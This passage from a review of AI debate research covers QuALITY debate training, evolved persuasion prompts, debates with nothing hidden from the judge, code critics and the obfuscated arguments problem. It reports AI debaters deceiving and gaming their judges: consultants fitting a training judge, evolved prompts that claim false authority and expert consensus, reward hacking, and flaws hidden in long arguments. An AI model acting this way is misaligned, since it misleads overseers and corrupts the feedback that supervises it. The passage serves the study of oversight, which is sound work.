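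They also trained consultants, using the same method but without an opponent. The judge accepted the untrained consultant's answer 36% of the time and the trained consultant's about half the time, but the judge's accuracy showed no trend. If accuracy stayed near its average of 68%, the judge went from accepting about 54% of right answers to 68%, and from about 18% of wrong answers to 32%, so training improved the consultant's defense of both by about the same amount.

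Training led the debater to quote 96% more words from the story and the consultant to quote 70% fewer. The consultant's drop was barely statistically significant because it varied so much between debates. In the trained consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in its first. The researchers then had GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training, judge both. The debaters' win rates with GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates under the training judge. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what worked on that particular judge.

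Arnesen and colleagues think that an opponent makes such tricks less rewarding, because a speech full of unsupported claims looks weaker beside one that quotes the story. This could explain debate's small lead over two separate consultants. But the trained debaters also showed the judge nearly twice as much of the hidden text, which might account for the 4 points even if their reasoning did not improve. Limiting how many words they could quote would have separated the effect of quoting more from that of reasoning better, though the researchers did not report such a test.

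### Evolving instructions instead of training the model

In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues improved a model's prompts without changing the model itself. They began with 35 short prompts in seven families, such as rationality, emotional appeal and deception. The prompts competed in debates over QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. After each tournament, the program discarded the half of each family with the lowest Elo ratings, and a language model wrote new variants of the survivors. The process ran for 20 generations with Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes, and the debaters, the judge and the writer of the variants were all Qwen 2.5 models.

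The researchers ran the process with two different goals. Under the persuasion goal, a prompt survived by winning debates. Under the truth goal, two prompts formed a team and survived if the judge picked the correct answer after their debate, so only this goal used the answer key. The table shows judge accuracy on the questions used during evolution minus accuracy on new questions, in percentage points, for the best 15 strategies under each goal. A large positive number means that the strategies worked much better on the questions they had evolved with.

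| Questions in each set | 7B model: persuasion / truth | 32B model: persuasion / truth | 72B model: persuasion / truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.3 / 11.7 | 1.5 / 3.3 | −7.1 / 2.6 |
| 5 | −2.8 / 4.7 | −1.9 / 0.0 | −2.3 / −6.0 |
| 10 | −1.1 / 4.8 | 0.0 / 2.5 | −0.7 / 2.3 |
| 100 | −0.4 / 0.2 | −0.3 / −1.9 | −0.4 / 2.8 |

The gap was smaller under the persuasion goal in ten of the twelve comparisons. The paper's headline figure, a gap up to 13.94 points smaller, comes from the smallest model with three questions. With 100 questions, the differences were between 0.6 and 3.2 points, and the truth goal did better for the 32B model. The confidence intervals are not very informative for the smallest sets, because they reflect variation between the 15 strategies and not the random choice of three questions.

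A smaller gap between accuracy on old and new questions also doesn't mean that the judge is more accurate. Strategies that leave the judge at 80% on old questions and 75% on new ones are better than strategies that leave it at 60% on both, even though the latter have no gap. A method that never sees the answer key cannot fit itself to the answers, so a small gap is expected. More usefully, Reedi and colleagues report that test accuracy under the persuasion goal often matched or exceeded accuracy under the truth goal.

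The debating instructions generalised to other QuALITY questions under the same rules. The researchers did not test other subjects or whether the models reasoned better outside a debate. Their questions were also probably easier, because they paired the correct answer with whichever option came next in the dataset instead of the one that readers had found most tempting.

In one run with the smallest model, strategies' ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with judge accuracy on new questions. This agrees with Khan and colleagues' tournament, but the strategies included a family that the program had deliberately kept bad, which makes a strong correlation easier to get.

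In another run with persuasion as the goal, strategies based on rational argument led for most of the 20 generations, but the deception family overtook them in the last two. Its evolved prompts instructed the debater to present itself as a leading authority and to claim broad agreement among experts. The published instructions for debaters and judges don't mention verified quotations, so the judge had little protection against such claims. Reedi and colleagues advise against using persuasion as the only goal because it can reward deception.

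### Later training runs

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, also trained models on QuALITY, but let both sides read the passage. They tested a newer form of debate in which one model, the prover, breaks the claim that an answer is correct into smaller claims. A second model, the estimator, gives each of these a probability of being true. The prover then chooses which claim to break down next, and should pick the one where the estimator's probability is furthest off. A stronger model checks the last claim. In theory, this keeps a dishonest prover from hiding a flaw in a complicated argument.

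The models, mostly Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, did not learn. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed from its starting point. Guan and Hou conclude that a game can reward honesty in theory and still fail to teach it. However, their main run lasted at most 100 rounds and updated the prover only every fifth round, or at most 20 times. The smaller claims also often had little to do with the original one. The run is stronger evidence that this kind of training is hard with small models than that the game's rules are at fault.

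*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) names only two earlier studies that trained debaters on QuALITY, by Radhakrishnan and by Arnesen and colleagues. Its experiments, run at Google DeepMind, use a much stronger model and mathematics problems that the judge can read in full. Instead of assigning answers to the debaters, they have one copy of the model propose a solution and another criticise it, so training can change which answers the model gives as well as how it defends them.

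## Debates in which no text is hidden

A judge who can read a mathematics problem in full can work out the answer without the debaters, which Hask's judge could not do. The baseline is then the judge's own answer, which is harder to beat than a coin flip. If the gains with hidden stories came mostly from the contest between the debaters, a good part of them should remain when everyone has the same information, but little should remain if they came mostly from debaters passing on pieces of a text.

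Some arithmetic shows how much harder the baseline is. Let a be the judge's accuracy alone, c the share of the judge's wrong answers that a debate corrects, and d the share of the right answers that it spoils. Debate raises accuracy only if

c(1 − a) > d·a

If the judge starts at 50%, c only has to be larger than d, but if the judge starts at 85%, c has to be at least 5.7 times as large.

Comparisons with the hidden-text experiments are rough, because most researchers who stopped hiding the text also changed the subject from stories to science, mathematics or code.

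### GPT-4 arguing with itself

Before they settled on QuALITY, Khan and colleagues spent a few weeks on debates in which no text was hidden from the judge, to see whether a model could improve its own answers this way. GPT-4 argued for each of two possible answers to a question, and GPT-4 also judged. On nine of ten public benchmarks, the judge was less accurate than GPT-4 answering alone. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

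The baseline for each benchmark was the best of four ways to prompt a single model: asking it outright, showing it five worked examples, having it reason step by step, and having it plan before solving. This favours the baseline slightly, because the best of several results is partly luck, but luck is unlikely to explain the results on nine out of ten benchmarks.

GPT-4 scored above 70% on all of these benchmarks when asked directly, so debate could raise its accuracy only if it was more than twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The researchers therefore tried GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which GPT-4 scored below 40% even with examples and step-by-step reasoning. Their impression, which they did not measure, was that the debaters knew too little about these questions to argue persuasively. When the judge and debaters are copies of one model,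 they know the same things, so a question hard enough that the judge needs help is also too hard for the debaters.

The subject matter also caused problems. A debater can defend a wrong answer about a story with a few misleading lines, but defending a wrong answer to an exam question requires a false proof. Models that had to write one often conceded or admitted to errors they had put into their own solutions, and rewording the instructions did not stop them. Debate fell short of the baseline even with the help of these concessions.

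Khan and colleagues also had GPT-4 debate before a less capable judge, Claude 2, which had the same information. On benchmarks such as MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, Claude 2 did no better with the debates than without them. The researchers suspected that it could not weigh the arguments well enough, and they recommended trying again with the next generation of models.

### A general title for a narrower result

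Khan and colleagues reported these failures in an appendix to a paper whose title says that debating with more persuasive models "leads to more truthful answers". Their original abstract said that debate consistently helps models and people answer questions. Critics objected in an online discussion that this claimed too much. One of them wanted the abstract to say that the result came from a single dataset, with debaters who knew something that otherwise similar judges did not. Since debate had failed elsewhere, the critic argued, readers should conclude that the researchers had found a case in which debate works well. The critic considered this weaker evidence than choosing an interesting task first and then finding that debate works on it.

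Another critic worried about people in AI governance who read only the title, and suggested changing "leads" to "led". The reply was that a title has no room for caveats and may name the idea a paper is meant to support.

The criticism of the abstract seems right, because success in one of several settings is weaker evidence about debate in general than success in the only setting tried. But the researchers had a reason to choose QuALITY, since a judge without the text has to rely on the debaters, and they disclosed what had failed before. They accepted the point about the abstract, and the published version limits the claim to "the QuALITY comprehension task", though its title is unchanged.

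Valentine, who replied for the team, regarded the early failures as weak evidence because the team had given up on those tasks quickly and had not trained any debaters. He also thought that a model's failure to improve by debating itself was little evidence of whether debate can help a weaker supervisor. To test that, he proposed waiting for a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 and having it debate with GPT-4 as the judge. All information would be shared, and the questions would be ones that the stronger model answers much better than GPT-4 when each works alone. If GPT-4 did no better as a judge than by answering directly, he would count that against debate.

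### Comparing debate with the judge's own answer

A few months later, Kenton and colleagues published a similar comparison in which Gemini Pro 1.5 debated and weaker models judged. On the tasks with a hidden article, judges usually did better with a debate than without help, but even a weak judge did better still by reading the article.

The table shows what happened on the five text tasks with nothing hidden. Kenton and colleagues chart the accuracies without printing them.

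| Judge | Accuracy after debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Lower |

On questions about images, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, the difference was not significant either (p = 0.11).

Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the results with GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as judges. Gemini Pro 1.5 is no weaker than the debaters, so its results provide little evidence about supervising a stronger model, and Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to benefit from a debate. They conclude that debate has either a small advantage or none over the judge answering alone. The one statistically significant gain is weak evidence, because five independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about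 23% of the time even if debate made no difference to any judge.

The choice of wrong answers may have kept the gains small. For most of the multiple-choice tasks, the experimenters paired the correct answer with a random wrong option instead of the most tempting one. A random option is easier to reject without help, which raises the judge's baseline accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judges' training also put debate at a disadvantage. Developers tune models to answer questions directly, because users ask questions and most benchmarks consist of them, while judging a debate is an unfamiliar task. Kenton and colleagues expect that some training in judging would help. In line with this idea, having the judges reason step by step before deciding made no significant difference or lowered their accuracy in these experiments, perhaps because a weak judge then relied on its own reasoning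 and disregarded the debaters' better reasoning.

They read twelve debates on TruthfulQA that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater read it in a way that suited its answer. Another could not be settled without outside information. The QuALITY experimenters had removed ambiguous questions in advance, and a quotation from the story could supply missing information. Hidden-text debate may therefore succeed partly because a text settles the questions, regardless of whether the judge can see it.

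### People who start with the wrong belief

In two later studies, people judged factual claims. No text was hidden from them, but they were not experts and many held mistaken beliefs.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people judged disputed claims about COVID-19, and debate led consultancy by ten points overall. The gain was 15.2 points for people with mainstream beliefs but 4.7 points for sceptics, who most needed correcting. In a parallel experiment, model judges told to imitate people with these beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people and 69.8% for models without a persona. The models may already have known the facts from their training data, so these scores do not show how much they learned from the debates.

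For each of their ten scientific and technological subjects, Carro and colleagues wrote ten pairs of narrower statements, one true and one false, and Claude Opus 4.5 defended both in a three-round debate. One debate was about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The true statement was that the policy restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it dealt with exploratory research. Someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed would find the false statement more plausible. Each participant chose a statement, read one debate or consultancy, and chose again.

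Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant change (p = 0.028), and went from 51.3% to 48.8% in consultancies. The study had 507 participants, but they were spread over five conditions. The published percentages correspond to 38 correct answers out of 92 before a debate and 53 after, and to 41 out of 80 before a consultancy and 39 after.

Debate gained more partly because the people who read debates started ten points lower than the people in consultancies, and so had more mistakes to correct. In the final scores alone, debate's nine-point lead could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.25), and its 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing (p ≈ 0.17). The study is good evidence that debates changed more wrong answers to right ones than the reverse, but weaker evidence that people end up well informed.

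Carro and colleagues also asked some participants about a different question on the same subject after the debate. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which they present as a sign that the benefit transfers. But the confidence interval for the final score runs from 49% to 67%, so the score is compatible with guessing. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when groups voted after reading a debate, with more weight given to confident members.

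Supersonic airliners are well known, but few of the participants can have known much about 1970s policy on them, so the debaters were a source of facts, as they are for a judge who cannot see a story. Carro and colleagues think that debate helps most when it supplies information that the judge lacks, and less when it has to change an existing belief. Their judges also had no checker to confirm that a fact was real. This may partly explain why they scored so far below the 88% that people reached in debates about hidden stories, although the subjects and judges also differed.

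### Model judges that already know the facts

The same debates helped model judges much less. The table shows the accuracy of six of these judges when Carro and colleagues gave them no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
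| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Five of the six models started above 84% accuracy, presumably because the facts were in their training data. At that level, a debate can correct a large share of a model's mistakes and still lower its accuracy by changing a small share of its right answers to wrong ones. Consultancy was no better, lowering Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%.

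GPT-4o judging Claude Opus 4.5 is close to the pairing Valentine wanted to see, and the debates did not help. But GPT-4o already knew most of the answers, so there was not the large gap between debater and judge on these questions that he also asked for.

To create judges that were often wrong, the researchers instructed models to hold the mistaken view of each subject. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debates and 8.1% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 3.5% to 20.2%. The models had to answer from an assigned point of view but also revise it if the arguments were strong enough. The two models may have weighed these demands differently. If so, the results reflect how they followed instructions as much as how they changed their beliefs.

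Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is neither too close to the debaters nor too far below them. They did not vary this gap directly and call their explanation tentative. It does not easily explain the results for people and Gemma 3 4B. Both were presumably far behind Claude Opus 4.5, yet people gained 16 points and Gemma lost 25. It may matter more that people knew little about these subjects but could reason about what they read, while Gemma knew a fair amount but was easily confused.

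### Code and logic puzzles

The clearest gains without a hidden text come from problems where anyone can, in principle, check an answer. Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule from examples of coloured grids. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution but could not reliably tell whether the solution was right.

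The debates used a format that Elasky and Nakasako had described in a February 2026 post about coding and reasoning tasks. One model, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. A copy of the same model, the critic, chooses whether to agree or disagree, so neither has to defend a claim it considers false. The judge then accepts or rejects the solution. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its solution without a critic.

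Plain accuracy would reward a judge that simply accepts everything, so the researchers used a measure called macro-F1. For the correct solutions it takes

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

then does the same for the incorrect ones, and averages the two. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 70%. Its F1 is 0.82 for the correct solutions and 0 for the incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

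| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems | Share solved alone: proposer / judge | Debate's gain over consultancy (macro-F1 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | 1.4 |
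| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two differences are not statistically significant. With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points, and the researchers treat the lower number as the reliable one.

In the three pairs that gained, debate helped mostly by reducing the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted, which fell by 7 to 10 points. The share of right solutions that they rejected barely changed. If the verdicts are to be used to train a model, accepting fewer wrong solutions is more useful than rejecting fewer right ones.

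The gap in problem-solving ability between debater and judge does not explain which pairs gained from debate. The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, trailed its debater by 13 points and did not gain, while Qwen3.5-35B trailed by less than 9 and did. Elasky and colleagues found that in the pairs that gained, the critic was better at recognising wrong solutions than the judge was when it saw only the solution, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic had no real advantage, and the judges checked less once there was a critic. In the correct verdicts by gpt-oss-20B that the researchers reviewed, the judge did its own checking 67% to 82% of the time under consultancy but only 16% to 31% under debate. In the rest, it mostly summarised what the participants had said.

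Both conditions held or failed together in all five pairs, so it is impossible to tell which one matters. The researchers present their account as a hypothesis. It would explain why the gains in the earlier studies were so uneven, and a supervisor could test for both conditions before relying on debate.

In the pairs that gained, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. The judge had largely adopted the critic's opinion, which is sensible when the critic is better informed and has no reason to mislead. The judge's task is harder in the hidden-story experiments, because one debater always argues for a wrong answer. The results with no hidden text therefore show that a weak judge can benefit from an independent critic, but not whether it would catch a dishonest one.

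On the code problems, two independent consultancies still did worse than debate with a critic. Arnesen and colleagues found that two consultants captured most of debate's advantage over a single consultant, but their consultants defended opposite answers. When each consultant instead defends its own solution, the second adds support but neither looks for faults.

Kenton et al., Elasky et al. and Carro et al. did not train their debaters. Carro et al. report more encouraging results from two 2026 studies that trained debaters. In one, training with a weaker model as judge raised accuracy on mathematical reasoning, though the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. The other, from Google DeepMind, found that debate training led to less exploitation of flaws in the reward than ordinary training on a model's ratings.

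### When neither side can find the flaw

The critics in the study by Elasky and colleagues succeeded by pointing to a small piece of evidence, either an input that made a program produce the wrong output or a grid that did not fit the proposed rule for a puzzle. The judge could check the objection without solving the problem, much as Hask's judge can read the line about the four cups without having read the story.

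Quotations make it especially easy to refute false claims in debates about a hidden story. The honest debater can search the whole story for a line that contradicts the opponent, and the judge has only a sentence or two to read. The dishonest debater can misinterpret the story but cannot make it longer or more complicated. Kenton and colleagues doubt that people supervising much more capable systems will have anything as convenient as a quotation checker.

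An argument about mathematics or science may have hundreds of steps, and the person making it decides how many. In 2020 Barnes, who had worked on debate experiments with human debaters, described what is now called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater gives a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, but neither the honest debater nor the judge can find the mistake. The dishonest debater may not know where it is either.

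The example of the prime numbers shows why this breaks the original argument for debate. Alice claims a false total for the primes below a million, and Bob wins by naming the false half of the range about twenty times in a row. He can do so only if he knows how many primes each half contains. Suppose that he has seen the true total in a book but cannot count primes himself. He knows that Alice is wrong, and that at least one of her two halves must be wrong, but he has to guess which. If only one half is false each time, his chance of following the error through twenty splits is

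(1/2)²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,000,000

Once he picks a true half, Alice can answer truthfully for the rest of the debate. The judge checks the last number, finds it correct, and decides for Alice.

Bob could instead say that the argument contains a mistake that he cannot find. This is true, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a long argument that is correct. If the judge rejects every long argument that faces this objection, honest debaters can no longer defend answers that need long arguments. If the judge accepts every argument in which nobody has found a flaw, a dishonest debater can win by hiding the flaw well. A better judge does not solve this, because the judge has no evidence to tell the two cases apart.

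Experiments in which no text is hidden have mostly failed in other ways. In the logic debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 misjudged, the losing debater had often found the flaw, but the judge ignored it. Elasky and colleagues say the problem does not directly apply to their format, because the theory assumes a different structure of argument and rebuttal and specific limits on what each side can compute. Prover-estimator debate, which Guan and Hou could not get small models to learn, is an attempt to solve the problem by changing the rules.

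Debates over a hidden story can hardly produce an obfuscated argument. When Debater B's opponent invents a well, B knows which claim is false and lacks only a quotation to prove it false. If the text were too long for the debaters to search, as the scientific literature is, B might not know whether a claim was false.
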